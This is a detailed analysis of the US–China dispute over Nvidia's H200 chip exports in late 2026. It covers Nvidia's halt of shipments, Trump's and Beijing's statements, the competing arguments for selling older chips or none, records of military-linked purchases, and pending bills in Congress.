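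Sales to China may have contributed to the surprises in the first two rows. If analysts followed Nvidia's guidance and expected nothing from China, the $2.4 billion accounts for just over a third of the surprise in total revenue and about two-fifths of the surprise in data-centre revenue. The last row is a better test of how much Nvidia needed those sales. Nvidia assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, which was still almost $5 billion above what analysts expected. Oreskovic (2026) made that forecast the headline of *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

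Kress also raised Nvidia's prediction of revenue growth in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Investors had wondered whether the company would drop the earlier figure. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, it will finish fiscal 2027 with about $424 billion in revenue. Five extra percentage points of growth on that amount would add about $21 billion, compared with $9.6 billion from four quarters of China sales at the October rate. Kress said the new prediction took account of how soon data centres would be ready, how strong and lasting demand was, and whether customers could finance their purchases.

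Nvidia forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, would fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%, but the halt was probably not the main reason. On $130 billion of revenue, that fall reduces gross profit by about $4.4 billion. The chips sold to China brought in about $1.8 billion of gross profit in the October quarter if they earned Nvidia's average margin, and less if Nvidia absorbed much of the tariff.

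Eastmoney listed the management upheaval, the new US export rules and the pressure on margins as uncertainties still facing the company, but did not list the lost H200 sales.

Nvidia may also find other buyers for the H200s it no longer sends to China. Kress said customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that the cloud companies Nvidia supplies were using all their Nvidia computing power. Rental prices reflect demand for chips already installed, so they do not prove that buyers want new H200s when Blackwell and Rubin are available. Still, Nvidia is in a better position than it was with the H20, a chip made for China that left it with a $4.5 billion charge. Even then, Nvidia sold some H20 stock outside China, and Fortune reported a $180 million benefit from those sales in one quarter.

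The halt could reduce Nvidia's future growth more than its current revenue. KeyBanc's analyst thought China could spend $30 billion a year on H200s, about 7% of the revenue Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027. Nvidia never included sales on that scale in its forecasts, so it did not have to lower them when the shipments stopped.

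## What Trump and Beijing said after the halt

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad and on chip shipments to five other countries. The Chinese government objected to the rule on 17 November, hours before Nvidia's earnings call, and was not responding to the halt that Kress announced that day. Trump said later that week that he wanted to sell China only older chips, without saying which ones. China's foreign ministry then declined to say whether the two governments were discussing such sales.

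### Beijing's protest of 17 November

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to a question about the new rule at a regular press briefing by calling such measures "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means applying US law to trade between China and other countries. Guo also accused the US of breaking "common understandings" between the two sides and said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests.

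China's commerce ministry went further the same day, saying in a statement, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures." *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the statement from other news reports. The ministry also asked for talks. The quoted passages contain no deadline or specific countermeasure, and "persists" is vague, since the US had already issued the rule.

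China had a way to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

Neither statement was a reaction to Nvidia's halt, because 17 November ended in Beijing at 11 a.m. New York time, and Nvidia reported its results after the US stock market closed that afternoon. The protests were not a request for H200s either. China was itself restricting imports of the chip, and a government can object to export controls without wanting to buy everything they cover.

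### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The two held talks the next day, their third meeting of the year.

In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran, energy shipments, the trade balance and Chinese purchases from American farmers. He told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Ng listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

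According to China Money Network's summary of the official Chinese account, both sides promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi urged both sides to manage disagreements they could not settle immediately. The summary does not mention chip sales. China Money Network also reported that Trump "appeared to separate" limits on the most sophisticated chips from continued sales of less advanced products, but it gave no quotation to support this interpretation.

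George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might prefer to start with something easier than chips, such as farm trade. Trump's delegation was another obstacle to a quick concession, because it included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule Beijing was protesting.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the US administration. That would give Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump personally while his ministries threatened retaliation. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change US policy (China Money Network).

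### Trump's press conference of 20 November

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump was asked whether he was considering easing chip export bans after seeing Xi. "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," he answered, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026), a Reuters report. He later added, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He said China makes chips too, and "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make ...".

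Trump was setting an upper limit on what China could buy, with no minimum. His last sentence is an argument for selling, since it implies that refusing would only push China to make more of its own chips. But he did not ask for sales to resume, and since he doesn't mind "if none go", he has no objection to Nvidia's halt. He did not mention the H200, the halt or the 25% tariff in the remarks that Reuters quoted.

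Trump also did not say what the "very comprehensive deal" would cover. The reporter had asked about chips, so he may have meant an agreement that included them. But the two governments also had a trade truce to renew before 10 January 2027, and their leaders expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, so he may have meant the wider trade negotiations.

Trump made a similar remark before approving H200 sales in December 2025. After meeting Xi in South Korea that October, he said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). One precedent is not enough to predict another approval, but it is a reason not to dismiss the November remark.

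### Guo's reply of 23 November

On 23 November a Reuters reporter asked Guo for a response to Trump's comments and whether China was talking with the United States about buying such chips. Guo replied only that China had already stated its position on US export controls, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

His answer left the second question open. He was presumably referring to the position he set out on 17 November, which concerned what the United States forbids, not what China wants to buy. Newtalk thought he was avoiding a confrontation over the chip trade. That is plausible, but he could have given the same reply whether or not talks were under way.

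The wording of the question may have made it harder to say yes. Newtalk's Chinese version translated Trump's "older" chips as "relatively backward" ones, and a Chinese official would have had little to gain from announcing that his government was negotiating to buy those.

### Which chips count as "older"

Trump did not say how old a chip had to be, or what it had to be older than. If he was counting generations, the H200 had fallen further behind since he approved it in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* noted that Blackwell was Nvidia's top generation at the time and Rubin was due in 2026, so the H200 was then one generation behind. By November 2026 Nvidia was selling Rubin in volume, which put the H200 two generations behind.

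The table applies three possible meanings of "older", with Rubin as the newest generation. It also includes Ampere, the generation that came before Hopper and includes the A100.

| Minimum distance behind Rubin | Best generation China could buy | Example | TPP | Share of Rubin's TPP | Below the January rule's TPP limit of 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | Blackwell | B200 | about 36,000 | 26% | No |
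| Two generations | Hopper | H200 | about 15,800 | 11% | Yes |
| Three generations | Ampere | A100 | 4,992 | 4% | Yes |

A two-generation gap is closest to the existing licensing policy. With a one-generation gap, China could buy chips with more than twice the H200's computing speed, and BIS would have to loosen its January rule. A three-generation gap would end H200 sales.

Any fixed gap in chip generations would also allow sales of better chips over time. When Nvidia releases the generation after Rubin, Blackwell will be two generations behind and would qualify under the rule that now allows only Hopper. A fixed performance limit, like the one in the January rule, stays the same until officials change it.

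A chip's age is a poor guide to its performance. Nvidia released the H20 and the H200 at about the same time, in early 2024, yet the H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. Nvidia could also design a slow chip using its newest technology. Before he approved the H200, Trump considered sales of a Blackwell chip called the B30, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. A cut-down Blackwell chip could be newer than the H200 but weaker, so the phrase "only older" does not settle whether Nvidia could sell it.

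### Huang's return and the remark on Blackwell

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, six days after its chair told investors it did not intend to. Trump had encouraged the move. Huang later told senators that the president had called him twice during his absence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

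Within a week of announcing the halt, Nvidia was again led by its most prominent supporter of sales to China. His return made a restart more plausible, but the company would still need US licences and Chinese import permits.

On 29 November, as Trump returned to the White House, reporters asked him whether China should have access to Blackwell. "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell," he said, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). This was his clearest statement about which chips counted as "older", and it ruled out the one-generation reading, at least for the time being.

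In the same conversation he said that Nvidia had two new chips coming "fairly soon" that would "make Blackwell obsolete". He didn't name them. He had earlier allowed for selling Blackwell to China once it was out of date, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), so his refusal may end when the new chips arrive.

He also said that Blackwell put the United States "10 years ahead of anybody", nine days after warning that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones. The two claims are compatible if he thinks China can match Nvidia's older chips but not its newer ones. He has not said how close he thinks China is to matching either.

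### The business warning and Congress

On 30 November the administration warned US companies that recent moves by Beijing had made it increasingly risky for companies in China to comply with American law. It said they might need to rethink their relationships in the country, according to PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026).

A warning of this kind can affect the H200 arrangement without cancelling a chip licence or forbidding a sale. If Chinese authorities made it dangerous to hand over the security and customer details that a US licence requires, Nvidia could struggle to qualify, even if buyers wanted the chips and the US government was willing to approve the sales.

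Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to set their own limit. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the main one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

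If the ban took effect in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028. Until then, Trump could not allow Blackwell sales on the grounds that newer chips had made Blackwell old enough to sell. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would not by itself stop H200 sales, which would still depend on BIS. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain with Congress.

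Scott's committee questioned Huang on the day of the endorsement. It also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the H200 licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

In an article published that day by China's state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts said Washington was using the Nvidia controversy as leverage for tougher restrictions. They said the restrictions would hurt American companies and speed up China's development of alternatives (Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026)). Their comments did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

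### The legal status of the arrangement

Like Trump's December 2025 post about the H200, these remarks did not change the law by themselves. To write "only older chips" into the rules, BIS would have to define the phrase or rely on the January performance limits.

The January rule appears to have stayed in force after the halt. Faisal wrote on 4 December that Washington still allowed H200s into China case by case. Xinhua and Stanciuc describe the 16 November rule, which formally changed US export controls, as covering remote access and shipments to other countries, not licensed H200 sales to buyers in China. In the remarks reported here, Trump did not say he had changed the tariff proclamation.

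The status of individual licences is harder to establish because BIS can suspend or revoke them without publishing a new rule. In mid-November the House of Representatives disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China, according to Newtalk. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia delivered about 120,000 H200s in the October quarter. If all the approvals were for H200s, roughly 760,000 approved chips remained unshipped at the end of that quarter, or slightly fewer counting small deliveries before August. The total may include other models, such as AMD's, and the Commerce Department has not said how many of the approvals are still valid.

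## The case for selling China older chips

When Trump said on 20 November that China would make whatever chips the United States refused to sell, he was shortening a case that Huang, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks had been making since 2025. They disagree about how much to sell, but the case as a whole has five premises:

1. China will build powerful AI with or without American chips.
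2. Developers who work on Nvidia chips come to rely on Nvidia's software and find it costly to leave.
3. Sales in China pay for American research.
4. A ban gives Huawei a protected home market, from which it can grow and export.
5. A chip a generation or more behind Nvidia's best leaves the American lead intact.

If all five are true, refusing to sell costs the United States money and influence and barely slows China down.

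### China's own computing power

Huang gave his fullest defence of the first premise in April 2026 to Patel, who deliberately argued the opposing side. Patel asked whether more chips would let Chinese labs sooner build something like Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane" computing capacity, which China had in abundance. He said China also had half the world's AI researchers, plentiful energy, and empty data centres with the power connected.

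Patel objected that Chinese factories were stuck on an older "7-nanometre" production process and that their chips had slower memory. Huang answered that China could use more chips. This can work because two chips that each have half an H200's memory bandwidth, and each store half of a model's weights, can together read the whole model as fast as one H200, apart from the time they lose exchanging results. The two chips probably use more electricity, but that matters less where electricity is cheap.

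Cheap electricity can make up for the inefficiency of China's chips but not for a shortage of them, so the argument depends on how many China can make. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" and had just had a record year, but he gave no figure for their combined computing power. He also called 7-nanometre chips "essentially Hopper", which is generous because TSMC makes Hopper on a newer process and used 7 nanometres for the older A100.

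Huang and Patel disagreed mainly about whether China already had enough computing power to build the models Patel feared. Huang said it had more than enough, so extra chips would change little. Patel replied that no amount was enough, because a lab with more chips can always train a better model or run more copies of it. When pressed, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" By then he had dropped the claim that the chips would make no difference and was arguing only that the United States would gain more than it lost.

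### Dependence on Nvidia's software

The benefit Huang stresses most comes from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. AI researchers mostly write in higher-level tools, which call small programs, known as kernels, tuned for Nvidia hardware. Huawei's chips cannot run those kernels as they are. A lab that switches has to replace them, check that its models still give the same results, and work out why some parts run slower.

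Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese companies from overtaking them. Huang answered, "We are not a car," and compared CUDA to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them. Patel also noted that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang did not deny this but said switching took a lot of work.

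Both points can be right, because the cost of switching chips matters less to a large company. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which all had US approval to buy H200s, can afford engineers to support two kinds of chip. A small company in Africa or the Middle East that downloads a model will probably buy the hardware that model already runs best on, so Huang's argument is stronger for these users. Chinese labs publish many open models, whose weights anyone can download, and tuning them for Huawei chips first would give buyers elsewhere a reason to choose Huawei. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, released a model on Huawei chips first.

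Lutnick made the same argument more bluntly in July 2025, when the government was about to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. According to Quartz, he wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, describes this dependence as leverage, since the US government could threaten to withhold something China needed.

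### Research money and Huawei's home market

On an earnings call in 2025, Huang said that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Estimates of what the H200 could earn there are lower. The KeyBanc analyst's estimate was $30 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated $10 billion a year if China accepted the chip, according to Asianet Newsable.

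Even the higher figure is only about 7% of the revenue Nvidia expects this fiscal year, so losing that money seems unlikely to hold back its research. In fiscal 2026, the company's revenue from China fell, but its total revenue grew by more than half.

The same money would matter far more to Huawei, a much smaller maker of AI chips. Sales in China would pay for new designs, give its factories practice and encourage developers to write software for its chips. This would help it compete in other countries. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang said on the same call. Sacks argued that Huawei would like nothing better than a ban on American chips in China, "so they can dominate that huge market for themselves", according to The Daily Wire.

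Huang's own evidence for this premise raises a problem for selling China only weaker chips. In May 2025 he said export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%, Croucher reports. Nvidia had lost permission to sell the H20 only the month before, so it probably lost most of that share while it was still selling China chips designed to meet US limits. If the controls were to blame, selling slower chips did not protect Nvidia's position. But China was also promoting its own chipmakers, and the drop in market share alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

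### How far behind a chip should be

Supporters of sales have used several standards for which chips are safe to sell to China. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip". Lutnick said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chip, but also that it should stay "one step ahead" of what China could build. Lutnick's first rule depends on the best American chips and his second on the best chip China can build, so the two would set the same limit only by coincidence.

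Huang told Patel that Blackwell was 50 times Hopper, but did not say what he was measuring. He said its transistors were only about 75% better and credited the rest to chip design and software. By total processing performance (TPP), a B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H200. The 50-fold figure supports the idea that selling Hopper is safe, but it weakens his claim that China can simply use more of its own chips. If those chips are "essentially Hopper", China would need about 50 of them to match one Blackwell.

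Selling China only older chips also doesn't limit how many it can buy. The ten approved Chinese companies could order a total of one million H200s, with the same combined TPP as about 440,000 B200s. Huang partly addressed this in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, when he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

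### Wide access, older chips or none

Those two conditions would allow much more than the H200. Nvidia could sell Blackwell to China if American buyers already had plenty of Rubin chips. In written remarks to House members two days earlier, Huang accepted that national security required "boundaries" on sales. He told Patel that nobody was "advocating all or nothing", but he has consistently wanted the limits to leave Nvidia room to win the Chinese market. He also told the senators that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

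Sacks had the narrower aim of taking sales from Huawei. Before Trump approved the H200, he said he "wouldn't give them the latest and greatest," but he thought the government should consider selling China "a less current chip" if doing so would take those sales.

Trump is willing to sell China older chips, but he would also accept selling none. He is much less committed to the sales than Huang or Lutnick, because anyone who believed that American power depended on keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia chips would object to selling none. Trump's position makes more sense if he sees the sales mainly as something to trade for money or concessions from Beijing.

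The 25% tariff could raise about $7.5 billion a year on sales of $30 billion. That is about 0.15% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year, which is too little to justify the sales to anyone who thinks they are dangerous. The revenue argument is also a reason to sell more chips, and more expensive ones, which conflicts with keeping China behind.

The diplomatic benefit could be larger. Lutnick linked the renewed H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). China makes most of these magnets, which are used in electric motors and weapons. Sacks said that as long as the United States needed some things from China, it would "have to reciprocate in some way".

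On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, host Jordan Schneider mentioned another possible benefit: China may be less likely to risk a conflict over Taiwan if it relies on chips that TSMC makes there. But China would have to rely on those chips heavily, and supporters of sales still have to show that it would.

### What the argument predicts

Each of the five premises implies something that observers could check, and so does the diplomatic argument, which is in the last row:

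| Claim | Expected if true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China will build AI anyway | Chinese labs keep pace without Nvidia chips | Labs delay or shrink models because they lack chips |
| CUDA keeps buyers dependent | Buyers stay with Nvidia when Huawei offers a similar chip | Large buyers switch quickly |
| Sales fund US research | Nvidia cuts research when it loses China sales | Research spending grows anyway |
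| A ban helps Huawei | Huawei grows faster when Nvidia is absent and slower when it returns | Huawei sells all it can make in both cases |
| Older chips are safe | The US lead in AI holds after large H200 deliveries | The lead shrinks, and H200s are a main reason |
| Sales improve relations | Beijing offers something in return | Beijing restricts the chips |

The H200 sales provide little evidence for or against this case because they lasted only a few months, and training a new model or moving to other hardware can take longer than that.

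### Where the premises conflict

Patel asked Huang how having better chips would help Nvidia beat Huawei if China would achieve the same results without them. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang replied. His answer is consistent to a point, since a buyer can prefer Nvidia's chips and still manage with Huawei's. But if Nvidia's chips are better, a buyer limited to Huawei's usually gets less computing power for the same money.

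A similar conflict affects the claim that sales hurt Huawei. H200s take business from Huawei only to the extent that Huawei could have filled the orders itself, and the rest add to China's computing power. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 100,000 H200s and Huawei can supply only 40,000. If the United States lets in 30,000 H200s, China's total rises to 70,000. Huawei's market share falls from 100% to 57%, but it still sells everything it makes. If Huawei could have supplied all 100,000, the same imports would cut its sales by 30,000 and add nothing to China's total.

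Huang describes Chinese chips as abundant, which fits the second case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for something closer to the first case. It reported that Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027 and could not match Nvidia's production volume.

The chip also has to be good enough to keep buyers but not good enough to help them catch up. Patel estimated that the H200 had two to three times the performance of Huawei's 910C. If that holds for arithmetic speed, the 910C is more than twice as fast as the H20, and buyers would choose the H20 only for its memory and software.

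In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a compromise in a letter to Lutnick. The United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities, and would limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The H200 is far too powerful to meet the first condition. A chip that met it might not sell, particularly with a 25% tariff. A chip that is 10% faster than Huawei's but costs 25% more is a poor purchase unless CUDA makes up the difference.

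A threat to cut off supplies gives the US leverage only if it might carry the threat out, but a buyer who expects a cut-off has good reason to find another supplier. Chinese companies experienced a cut-off in April 2025, when the US government stopped H20 sales without a grace period. Three months later, Lutnick said on television that he wanted them addicted to American technology. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that regulators pressed companies to stop ordering the H20.

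On 12 December 2025, within days of Trump's decision to allow the H200, Sacks cited a news report and said of China, "They're rejecting our chips." According to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he thought China had worked out the American strategy, and he was no longer sure it would succeed.

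## The case for selling China no advanced chips

Sacks took China's reluctance to buy the H200 as a sign that his strategy might fail. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called that reluctance "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" and wants the United States to sell China no AI chips at all. He thought the January licensing rule showed that no policy of selling chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security" (quoted in Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

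Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Members of Congress from both parties also want tighter limits, though most of the bills they support would not ban the H200.

The argument for a full ban has five premises. China's greatest shortage in AI is computing power. The H200 is far better than any chip China can make in large numbers. The United States cannot keep chips in civilian hands once they are in China. Each H200 uses memory and factory capacity that could serve another buyer. If a limit protects national security, a 25% payment does not make it safe to lift that limit.

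### China's shortage of computing power

David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, concedes much of what Huang told Patel. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he credits China with world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and sophisticated AI companies. He disagrees with Huang about chips, which he calls China's "principal chokepoint".

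His main evidence is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The institute put US production for 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s (late Blackwell chips) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. The comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals, chips already in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates China's total computing power.

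Chinese developers complain of a shortage too. According to Khawam, Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January 2026 that there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years, and named computing power as the main obstacle. Such statements are stronger evidence than American estimates because the speakers know their own companies' needs. But developers who want Beijing to allow more imports have a reason to stress the shortage.

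If this premise is right, Chinese labs should train larger models or serve more users soon after they receive large numbers of H200s. The deliveries should make little difference if Huang is right that China already has enough chips.

### The gap between the H200 and Huawei's chips

Citing the Council on Foreign Relations, Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Those figures describe chips that Trump refuses to sell to China. Feith also said that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then three months on the market, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. That comparison is more relevant to the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory.

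Khawam writes that the January rule's volume cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what he says Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

This premise will weaken if Huawei matches the H200 in late 2027, as it expects to. Once Huawei can make an equally good chip in large numbers, withholding the H200 will deny China much less.

Supporters of sales say a ban speeds up Huawei's progress. Feith replies that Beijing would pursue its own chips anyway, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable US controls. He says loosening the controls would "subsidize" that effort. His examples show that China seeks self-sufficiency even when it can buy from abroad, but a ban could still speed up Huawei's progress, because Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have more reason to order from Huawei.

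He also rejects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a measure of success. More American chips could help Chinese companies build better models and cloud services and sell them abroad in competition with American ones.

### Military use

The January rule bars military users but relies heavily on Nvidia and its customers to keep them out. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that the required certifications face "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the first companies to receive licensed H200s, as a "Chinese Military Company", though the listing does not show that Tencent has given the military access to those chips.

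*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, provides more specific evidence. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. A procurement record dated 21 October 2026 shows that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for its management school from a local supplier. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2001 and has denied most licences for exports to it since 2019.

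Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026, including these:

| Month | Buyer | Purchase or rental | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 882,700 in total |
| April | Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | Computing services using at least 24 A100s | 375,000 |
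| April | Beihang University | Four A800s | 489,000 |
| September | Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 |
| October | Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two H200s | 874,700 |

Beihang also has close ties to China's defence industry. The cybersecurity school's contracts covered the training of AI models, and the April contract at Northwestern Polytechnical covered structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use such simulations to design aircraft and missiles, but also bridges and cars. None of the purposes Baptista reports involves a named weapon, so the records are better evidence of who obtained the computing power than of how they used it.

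The records also do not show that licensed chips reached the university. Nvidia had shipped no licensed H200s to China when the cybersecurity school signed its contracts in January, so those servers either held chips that had entered China another way or were in another country. The two chips bought in October could have come from a licensed shipment, but the records contain little information about where any of the processors came from. The two chips cost about $61,500 each, three times the $20,000 that KeyBanc's analyst assumed. A middleman's markup on a scarce chip or the small size of the order could explain the difference.

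On 12 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, about the purchase. "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," she replied, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She also objected to the United States' use of "discriminatory lists". The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters.

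The case supports McGuire's claim that the US government cannot control who uses a chip inside China. But it also weakens the argument for a ban, because Northwestern Polytechnical was already under a near-total one. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, Mollman and Feldman report. Opponents of sales can answer that a large legal supply would make such purchases cheaper and harder to detect. If so, military-linked institutions can be expected to obtain more H200s, at lower prices, once licensed deliveries begin. A chip traced from a licensed buyer to a military laboratory would be much stronger evidence than anything in the procurement records.

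### Memory and factory capacity

A B200 needs up to 192 gigabytes of memory, while an H200 needs 141. The memory in the one million H200s that approved Chinese companies could order would therefore be enough for about 734,000 B200s, which together would have about two-thirds more arithmetic speed than the H200s. This assumes that memory is the only limit on production, but Nvidia also needs TSMC's factory capacity, which the two generations share.

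If this premise is right, American buyers face longer waits when Nvidia supplies China, and shorter ones when it stops. The actual sales probably had little effect, since they made up only 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. The effect would be larger if China bought the full million chips. The premise fails if Nvidia has spare capacity, or memory it cannot use in newer chips.

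Concern about American supply led to the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Faisal reports that Jim Banks, a Republican senator who championed the bill, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

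### Payment for lifting a security limit

Opponents see the 25% tariff as irrelevant to the danger, because a chip that would help China's military at $20,000 would help it just as much at $25,000. They also think the tariff harms the controls themselves. Khawam writes that the United States had long treated its national security controls as non-negotiable, and that the Trump administration turned them into a tool of trade policy. Feith made the same point: "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union."

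Once controls are open to negotiation, Beijing can demand changes to them. Feith cites a 2025 rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. The administration shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate, and listed companies could again buy through subsidiaries not on the list.

If payments weaken the limits, we would expect the government to approve better chips over time. The record so far is mixed. Trump approved sales of the H20 and, four months later, the much faster H200, but he has since refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, which would bring in far more money.

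### The cost to American companies

Nvidia and AMD would lose sales under a ban. Khawam expects even the proposed ban on newer chips to close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars. Feith accepts that export controls are no substitute for innovation and wants the government to help American companies sell more in other countries. The January 2026 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would offer some help of this kind by exempting qualifying US cloud companies from certain licences when they install chips in countries that are not adversaries.

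Some supporters of a ban would gain from it. As Khawam notes, American AI developers compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from Nvidia's chips. Amodei's position therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interests, just as Huang's serves Nvidia's.

Feith also conceded to senators in June that the lack of H200 deliveries to China in early 2026 might reflect Chinese resistance "as much as U.S. discipline".

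### The bills in Congress

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States. The bills that the two senators support leave the H200 on sale, subject to review:

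| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licences for other advanced chips | Passed a House committee 42–2; due to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | Due to join the defence bill |
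| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines | Due to join the defence bill |
| Meeks's bill | Ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200 | No committee vote by late January; not among the three bills joining the defence bill |

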